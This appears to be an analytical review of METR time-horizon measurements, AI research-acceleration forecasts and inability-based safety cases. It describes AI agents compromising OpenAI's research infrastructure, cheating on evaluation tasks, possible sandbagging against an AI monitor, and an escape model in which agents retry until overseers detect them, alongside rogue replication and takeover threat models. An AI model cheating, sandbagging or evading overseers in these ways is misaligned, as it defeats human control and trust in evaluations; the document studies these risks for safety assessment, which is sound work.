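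There is no comparable public record for Anthropic. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam, who complains about this, therefore uses almost no Anthropic data, so his comparison may not hold for the company.

The difference in human speed could account for a large part of the 33-fold gap, so that number is a poor measure of how wrong the benchmark is. But the difference in speed cannot explain why people had to rescue so many of the successful long tasks, or why agents are three times as successful at some kinds of research work as at others. Agents are still useful to researchers. iXBT reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. But researchers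 were supervising those agents, so this doesn't show that agents can work unsupervised.

### Tests of judgment

Much of research is deciding what to try and whether a result is any good. No program can grade those decisions, so METR's usual tests leave them out. In their November report, Kinniment and colleagues gave models two tasks that depend on judgment. One was to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. The other was to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse at this than people.

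On the first task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America quotes both phrases but also claims that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if a design can meet the bar by being competent, even if METR wouldn't want to use it. METR's own phrases are the better guide, and they describe fast improvement to roughly the minimum standard.

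Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work. Matt Putz, who contributed to the METR report, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

Judgment is hard to test partly because the answer key is itself somebody's judgment. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark measures taste in AI safety research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, once testers remove a shortcut, newer models score worse than older ones, and OpenAI's models fall below chance. Scores below chance mean the models disagree with the answer key more often than random guessing would, and Mowshowitz suggests that a difference in research philosophy may explain this. A low score could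 therefore mean that a model has bad judgment, or only that its views on research differ from those of the people who wrote the answer key.

Similarly, iXBT reports that OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They say the key ideas behind the recent flagship models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came mostly from people. Researchers who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, said they had developed some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them was not at all sure that the human advantage would last long.

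### Average reliability and a single success

These weaknesses count against automated research more than against some kinds of harm. Take OpenAI's October success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose a project consists of five such tasks in sequence, each building on the last, with nobody to correct the agent. All five succeed with probability

0.35⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Now suppose that agents make five separate attempts at such a task and need only one to work. The probability of at least one success is

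1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88%

Research without supervision mostly resembles the sequence, because an early error that nobody notices spoils what follows. Breaking into a computer system, or copying a model to an outside server, can resemble the separate attempts. OpenAI's September post contains evidence of both. During the same months, people had to step in during most of its agents' successful long tasks, and agents compromised the company's research infrastructure. After discovering the compromise, OpenAI temporarily shut down its training service on 20 July.

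The tests may also be better evidence about these harms than about research. An agent that tries to break into a system can usually tell whether it got in, just as a scoring program can. METR's tasks also cover many of the skills an AI would need to escape, including cybersecurity. Poor judgment about which research ideas deserve attention would be much less of a handicap here than in research.

The contrast doesn't always hold. When a research result is easy to check, such as how quickly a small model trains, a company can run a hundred agents and keep the best result. Some harms also require a long series of successes, since agents that escape must keep avoiding detection and paying for computing power. Repeated attempts help only if they are reasonably independent, and they don't help with tasks a model always fails, as GPT-5 did with some of METR's.

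Real failures also have consequences that METR's tests mostly leave out. Suppose each escape attempt succeeds with probability s, alerts the overseers, who then end the attempts, with probability d, and otherwise fails unnoticed, leaving the agent free to try again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

s / (s + d)

If s and d are both 5%, the agent succeeds half the time. If the overseers instead catch 45% of attempts, its chance falls to 10%, although it is just as capable. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to begin a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge.

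An error in the time horizon would still affect both timeline forecasts and estimates of loss-of-control risk, because evaluators use the same number for each. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it cited a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in judging the model a low-risk improvement, both for the automation of AI research and for rogue replication, in which an AI copies itself and operates outside human control. If tests overstate what agents can do in practice, automated research is further away and escape is less likely than the horizon suggests. If tests understate it, automated research is closer and escape is more likely. The two conclusions can shift by very different amounts, however. When the success rate on each task drops from 50% to 35%, the chance of completing five in a row falls from 3% to 0.5%, while the chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts falls only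 from 97% to 88%.

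## How do forecasters turn the trend into a date?

The simplest forecast needs a starting horizon, a doubling time, and the horizon an AI would need in order to reach some milestone. If h₀ is the starting horizon, H the required one and D the doubling time, the horizon must double log₂(H / h₀) times, and the wait is

wait = D · log₂(H / h₀)

A forecaster who expects the doubling time to change must add a rule for how it will change, and much of the disagreement over dates comes from those rules.

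This calculation starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, which is roughly where METR's TH1.1 tasks stopped giving reliable measurements. A working month of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or 7.0 doublings away. The dates below use METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the seven-month doubling time from its 2025 study.

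| Required horizon | Doublings | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One working year | 7.0 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

An error in the starting horizon shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the true horizon in April was 8 hours, each date would be one doubling time later, which is 3.6 or 7 months. An error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling, so it matters more for distant milestones. Using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 delays the forecast for a one-month horizon by a year and for a one-year horizon by two.

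The required horizon is the hardest of the three numbers to justify, because it depends on the kind of task. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 50% horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check now seem to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The post's author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from work inside AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or almost 16 months at the latest rate, so the forecast date for a one-month horizon could vary widely with the kind of work measured.

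A forecast can also start from company work. OpenAI's October success rates imply a horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes. If that doubles every five months, it reaches one month in spring 2029, two years after the earliest date in the table. The gap would be smaller if a month of an insider's work is harder than a month on METR's scale, because the milestone would then require a shorter horizon.

### When the doubling time changes

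Some forecasters expect growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January 2026 update, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year but predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep growing once it is large. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when METR's doubling time of 3.6 months on TH2 again implied tenfold growth a year.

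*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, by contrast combines a story that forks towards the end with numerical forecasts in the appendices, according to AXRP's interview with co-author Eli Lifland, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the story, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028, according to a co-author's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

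One method in the timeline appendix extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder". The forecasters simulated many futures, each with its own starting values. In some, the horizon kept doubling at a constant rate. In others, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

wait = D · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

With a starting horizon of 16 hours and an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, this brings the one-year horizon forward from spring 2028 to November 2027. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the wait can never exceed ten times D. Here that limit is 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in spring 2029.

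The blogger titotal criticized this curve at length in 2025. Because the curve reaches infinity on a fixed schedule, the data hardly affect the forecast. Suppose AI's horizon in April 2026 had been 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, or 3,600 times shorter. That would delay the one-year horizon by three and a half years with a constant doubling time, but by only about one year on the accelerating curve. The forecast therefore rests mostly on the assumed 10%, and METR's measurements provide very little evidence about that number.

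The forecasters conceded some errors in the model but defended its general shape. Their defense has some merit. A person who can run a ten-year project needs few new skills to run a twenty-year one, so later doublings should be easier than early ones, and an AI that could do everything people do would have no finite horizon. This argument supports some acceleration eventually, but it does not show that acceleration has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right amount.

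In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Lifland recalls that the model's estimate for the superhuman coder was December 2028, while his own median was 2030 because he allowed for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

### From a horizon to an amount of computing

The formulas so far make progress depend on the date, but progress comes from computing power and research. If growth in either speeds up or slows down, the trend over time should change too. The AI Futures Model, which the project built after *AI 2027*, replaces the date with "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. An algorithm that needs half the computing power for the same result doubles effective compute.

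Its milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version reached a date in four steps:

1. Fit the relation between horizon and effective compute to past models.
2. Choose the horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Read off the effective compute at which the fitted curve reaches that horizon.
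4. Simulate how quickly effective compute grows, including the speed-up from AI that helps with the research, and find when it reaches that amount.

The third step is sensitive to the shape of the curve. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, 125 times the starting horizon. If the horizon grows in proportion to effective compute, reaching it takes 125 times as much effective compute. If the horizon grows only with the square root of effective compute, it takes 125², or about 15,600 times as much. If the curve bends upwards, it could take far less than 125 times as much.

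By August 2026 Lifland and his co-authors said this method had "huge weaknesses". They could not say which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagreed strongly about how far the horizon accelerates as effective compute grows, which can change the date enormously. The *AI 2027* forecast had the same two problems, and modelling the causes of progress had not removed them.

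### Uplift and revenue

The August update therefore added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It gave most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it.

They extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. In the simple version of the method, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

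The appeal of uplift is that the target matters less. The full AI Futures Model puts the uplift of an Automated Coder at 32 in the median case, and using 32 in place of 20 delays the simple forecast by less than four months. Uncertainty about the required horizon, by contrast, covers years. But uplift is much harder to measure than a horizon, and the present value matters a great deal:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder, at 5 months per doubling |
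|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper figure from a METR study that METR thinks is biased downwards | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | September 2027 |

Both ends of this range are uncertain. METR's figures are probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the experiment. Staff surveys are probably too high. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

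Forecasters also take the doubling time from the surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model in that period was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five months out of deference to colleagues. A constant exaggeration in the survey answers would not affect the doubling time much, but a growing one would, and exaggeration could easily grow if staff became more enthusiastic about AI.

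Another method starts from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original study, calculated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

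Revenue is the other new anchor. Lifland and colleagues fitted an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They guessed what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe and reflects work that AI can really do, since customers pay for it, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

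The growth rate is also disputed. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so part of the apparent acceleration reflects Anthropic's larger share of the total. Lifland and colleagues assumed that growth would slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. At sixfold annual growth, a tenfold error in the guessed revenue moves the date by about 15 months.

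The project also graded *AI 2027* against events, and the result again depended on uplift. In August it judged that reality was moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. Second Thoughts had objected to an earlier score of 65% because measured uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. One of the scenario's authors replied that company revenue, 80% of the predicted level in that scoring, had since exceeded the prediction.

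All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder, which he found encouraging. But he had guessed the parameters for each, so the agreement is weaker support than three separate measurements would be. The forecasters' overall medians, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

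### METR's study inside Anthropic

Less than three months later, evidence from a source other than time horizons moved all of these forecasts. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

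METR published its findings on 5 November, based mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other evidence and for disagreement within the team, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

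Models that Anthropic had not released affected the estimate. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader looking only at public models could still see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's estimate before the newest models was about 1.7.

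The published horizons, which cover public models, show no comparable break, since TH2's doubling time is close to the one TH1 gave for models from 2024 onwards. A trend fitted over several years could hide part of a change that began in October 2025, but METR's chart alone gave little reason to think that progress had doubled in speed.

The 1.9 also depends on METR's choices in the analysis, and Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

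METR listed other reasons it could be overstating or understating the acceleration. The estimate could be too high because AECI, like time horizons, relies on well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

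There is less public evidence on whether AI caused the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks they cannot account for how long it has lasted. METR guessed that AI now causes most of it, "perhaps ≈80%", and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

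Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so a 12-fold gain in labour could produce a far smaller gain in progress. If AI sped up overall progress 1.7-fold and labour really did rise 12-fold, then each doubling of labour raised the speed of progress by only about 16%. It is more likely that staff overestimate their gains, as METR's earlier criticism of such surveys would suggest.

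Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. Readers can examine the argument for 1.9 in some detail, but have to rely largely on METR's judgment for the 80%.

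### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to what a simple calculation gives: if progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

This surprised them. In August, even Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The figure was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in August the same group had judged that reality was behind that scenario.

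The group now forecast a later milestone than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is an AI system good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of reaching this before 2029. After METR's report all the authors expected it in 2027, provided nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. They used several methods:

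| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
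| The AI Futures Model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and needs the most care. The forecasters left the model's parameter ranges unchanged and kept only the simulated futures whose speed-up in November 2026 matched METR's finding. Only a small part of the model's range can produce such a speed-up, and progress there is already very fast. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste had matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the surviving runs then had slower growth than usual.

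Discarding runs this way makes sense if the model's structure is right and only its parameters were uncertain. But the model had rated the observation under 4% likely, which is also a reason to doubt the structure or the observation itself. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model and reached no firm conclusion. The February date is best read as what their model implies if METR's figure is right. Their own forecast of "some point in 2027" is appropriately wider.

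Research taste is a weak point for several of these methods, because models did poorly on some of METR's judgment tasks. However, in August Halstead mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If taste on checkable problems does not carry over to open research, the extrapolated dates for the milestone are too early.

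Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and warns against treating that outcome as the baseline. He also thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, when the companies described their own pace. Six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had more reason to be surprised, because he had expected a speed-up of between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year.

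The size of that surprise depends on which data we use. If the figure for all developers, 1.4, is nearer the truth than Anthropic's 1.9, then AI's 80% share gives a speed-up of about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. That would remove most of the reason for the November revision. METR saw the redacted evidence and still settled on a figure near 2, which is some support for it, but the published numbers alone are not enough to establish it.

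### If computing power grows more slowly

Each of these forecasts assumes that the inputs to research keep growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to horizons if one of them, computing power, did not. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the 50% horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The second equation describes how experiments improve algorithms. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ sets how much running more experiments helps.

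When E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Algorithmic progress therefore also depends on compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of that total, so halving the growth rate of compute doubles the horizon's doubling time.

For this to hold, a given percentage increase in training compute must always lengthen the horizon by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families. The Llama models all trained on the same text whatever their size, so some used compute more efficiently than others. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's training compute with the least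 that could have reached the same training loss, a measure of prediction error. The slope then explained 95% of the variation. Horizons levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and the researchers did not regard the test as decisive.

They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% success the delay is seven years. The method produces a longer delay at 80% because that horizon is shorter, so it has more doublings left when growth slows, and each of those takes longer.

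The delay therefore depends heavily on how far horizons get before 2028, and they have grown much faster than Whitfill and colleagues assumed. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 50% horizon reaches a month in spring 2027. The 80% horizon, which starts from Mythos Preview's four hours and needs 5.4 doublings, reaches a month in late 2027, still before the slowdown begins. At seven months per doubling, the 80% horizon would take until mid-2029, and a slowdown from 2028 would push that date back. The model still gives a good reason to distrust extrapolations into the 2030s, but its seven-year delay assumes the slower trend of 2025.

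METR's study also bears on the model's central assumption that progress follows computing power alone. Anthropic's progress sped up although its training compute did not grow faster than before, which should not happen under that assumption. Faster growth in experimental compute could still explain the speed-up. Whitfill and colleagues leave research labour out of the main model, and they acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI ever faster without more chips. In an appendix they add labour, so that the horizon's growth depends on both labour and compute. If AI counts as labour, rapid growth in labour could outweigh slower growth in compute. How far it could do so depends on whether researchers or experiments are scarcer, and Whitfill and colleagues disagree with the AI Futures Project more about that than about the horizon.

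### What still depends on the horizon

The forecasts use the horizon to very different extents.

| Forecast | Result | Role of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* timeline model, 2025 | Superhuman coder, December 2028 | Supplies the trend that one method extends |
| AI Futures Model, original version | Automated Coder | Sets the effective compute required |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Automated Coder, medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | One anchor of three, with less weight than uplift |
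| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | None in the simple extrapolations; possibly some through the parameters of the full model |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | One-month horizon at 50%, 2033 | Is both the data and the milestone |

A reader who completely distrusted METR's horizons would have to reject the original AI Futures Model and the calculation by Whitfill and colleagues. The August medians would lose one of their three supports. The November forecast would hardly change, because it is based on AECI, reports from Anthropic's staff and METR's judgment of how much of the acceleration AI has caused.

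AECI also measures well-specified tasks, so it faces the same objection as the time horizon, that such tests favour work a program can check. If AI is improving more slowly at everything else, the November dates are too early for much the same reason a horizon forecast would be. Uplift and revenue are less open to this objection because both depend on what AI does in actual work, but uplift relies on people's estimates of their own speed and revenue relies on prices. The time horizon is still the easiest of these measures for outsiders to check.

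## How do safety assessments use the same trend?

Forecasters pick a horizon and work out when AI will reach it. People who assess whether a model is safe turn this calculation around. They pick a date, often that of their next assessment, and work out how long a horizon AI could have by then. If h₀ is today's horizon, D the doubling time and w the wait, the answer is

h(w) = h₀ · 2^(w / D)

which is the forecasters' formula rearranged. If a model with that horizon would still be too weak to cause some harm, the assessors can conclude that the harm is unlikely before they look again.

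A forecaster wants the most likely doubling time in the formula, but a safety assessor wants the shortest plausible doubling time and the longest plausible starting horizon, because underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them.

### The inability argument

An inability argument is the argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause the harm in question. It has four steps:

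1. Name a harm and a way in which a model could cause it.
2. Estimate how capable the model would have to be.
3. Measure how capable it is.
4. Extrapolate to the models that developers will have before the next assessment.

The time horizon supplies a level for the third step and a growth rate for the fourth.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that advanced AI systems are safe, describes how to handle the second step with proxy tasks. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists strategies that could lead to disaster if the model had no restrictions. The team then designs tasks that any model able to carry out those strategies could also do, so a model that fails the tasks is too weak to carry them out.

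That inference holds only if the model fails even after its developer has trained it specifically on the tasks, since otherwise it might have the ability without showing it. The model must also keep failing as it learns or as the developer modifies it. Finally, the red team must be about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the model and its users are, which becomes harder to guarantee as models improve.

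The attraction of the argument is that nobody has to know what the model is trying to do. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), capability tests serve as evidence about the chance of an unacceptable outcome given that the model schemes, or secretly works towards aims its developers don't share. A rough way to write the whole risk is

P(harm) = P(able) · P(tries, if able) · P(gets past safeguards, if able and trying)

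If P(able) is 1%, the risk is at most 1%, even if the model is certain to try and nothing would stop it. In 2024 developers relied mainly on this argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches what a full case for a model of that time might look like, with a list of dangerous capabilities and evidence that the model lacks each one. The paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

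### METR's assessments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR applied the argument to two OpenAI models in 2025. METR concentrated on two threat models, or routes to catastrophe:

- **AI R&D automation:** AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion.
- **Rogue replication:** AI can acquire and maintain the resources it needs to run independently of people, and can stop people from shutting it down.

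METR regards both as precursors to an AI takeover. It thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low as long as models are capable of neither.

GPT-5, which METR assessed in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks by either route, with "incremental" meaning an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. On METR's original tasks and software, o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half, so the conclusion covered only a little over half a doubling, or roughly four months of growth at the seven-month rate. METR also came to see this kind of definition as circular, since a forecast that covers only small improvements cannot be wrong about a large one. Its next assessment covered a fixed period of six months instead.

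That assessment, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, shows the fourth step in detail. METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It resampled its data to get many plausible combinations of current horizon and growth rate for OpenAI's models, and projected each one forward. It started each projection 60 days early, because OpenAI might have had equally capable models in internal use before the release. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

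The result was a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. By comparison, seven months of growth from 2 hours 42 minutes gives about nine hours if the horizon doubles every four months, and under five and a half hours if it doubles every seven. To allow for other reasonable ways of extrapolating, METR set an upper bound of 20 hours. It judged that an AI with a 20-hour horizon would still be too weak for either threat model, but it did not say what horizon would be long enough.

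METR gave different reasons for the two threats. On research, it argued that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. This checking alone would keep the speed-up on that work below tenfold. A tenfold speed-up would require agents that need almost no oversight, but METR expected agents' 80% horizon to be about a quarter of their 50% horizon, so they would still fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

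Rogue replication requires an agent to hold on to money and computers while police and fraud-prevention teams try to stop it. METR thought this would take much more complex and reliable operations than its tests require. Agents also tended to do worse outside the tests. Some that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. This gap between tests and real work makes a horizon a doubtful basis for forecasting automated research, but it lets a safety assessor treat the measured horizon as a rough upper bound on what the model can do in practice.

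METR's second step is the weakest part of this argument. METR illustrated the 20-hour level with tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game and writing a program that works out when and where to stargaze. These tasks have no obvious connection to evading the police, and some of them were hypothetical. METR judged that 20 hours is too short based on its experience with earlier agents, just as the forecasters chose a horizon for an Automated Coder based on theirs.

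Events since then have narrowed the margin. In February 2026, METR's central estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, close to the worst case METR had projected for OpenAI's models in April. By May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours, so it could not have told whether a model had crossed the 20-hour threshold. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold uplift, which exceeds METR's tenfold threshold if taken at face value. Staff probably overestimate their gains, but an assessor could no longer dismiss that threshold as distant.

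### Could the horizon have been too low?

An inability argument fails if the test understates what the model can do, so METR recalculated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon using assumptions more generous to the model.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 2 h 42 min |
| Leave out seven tasks with faults | 3 h 28 min |
| Count successful cheating as success | About 3 h 50 min |
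| Both changes together | About 5 h 15 min |

The last figure has an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours, and the upper end is less reassuring than the central value. Still, the model's actual time horizon would have to be more than seven times its measured one to reach 20 hours. It also failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR looked at 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign of it. Only 31 of these came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that counts towards the horizon. METR checked those with an AI monitor that had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. This sample was too small to rule out occasional sandbagging. If the model had sandbagged in one attempt in twenty, a monitor with that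 detection rate would have had about a 29% chance of missing it in all 31 transcripts. But if the model's curve was as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, failing one attempt in twenty on purpose would shorten its horizon by only about 16%.

METR also relied on three statements from OpenAI without verifying them. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that METR had all the techniques and internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR had introduced this "assurance checklist" for GPT-5, and warned at the time that extending the approach would take considerable work as models improved. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the reports before publication. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information,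 and it did not change its conclusions at their request, but it cautions readers against treating the reports as formal oversight.

### When the measurement failed

The third step of the argument failed for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. The first estimate is below the 20-hour bound from the previous November and the other two are far above it, so METR could not use the horizon to tell whether the model was too weak to be dangerous.

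METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and so concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

| Model and date | 50% horizon | How METR looked ahead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | Improvements no larger than from o3 to GPT-5 | Either threat unlikely |
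| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | Upper bound of 20 hours over six months | Either threat unlikely, if the trend holds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | No projection | Would not fully automate AI research |

In November 2025, METR measured the model and found that it was on trend, so the measurement could have revealed a break in the trend. In the last assessment, in June 2026, the trend was instead part of the reason for believing that the model was not unusually capable. METR had lost its best check for a jump in capability, although the other benchmarks could still have revealed one.

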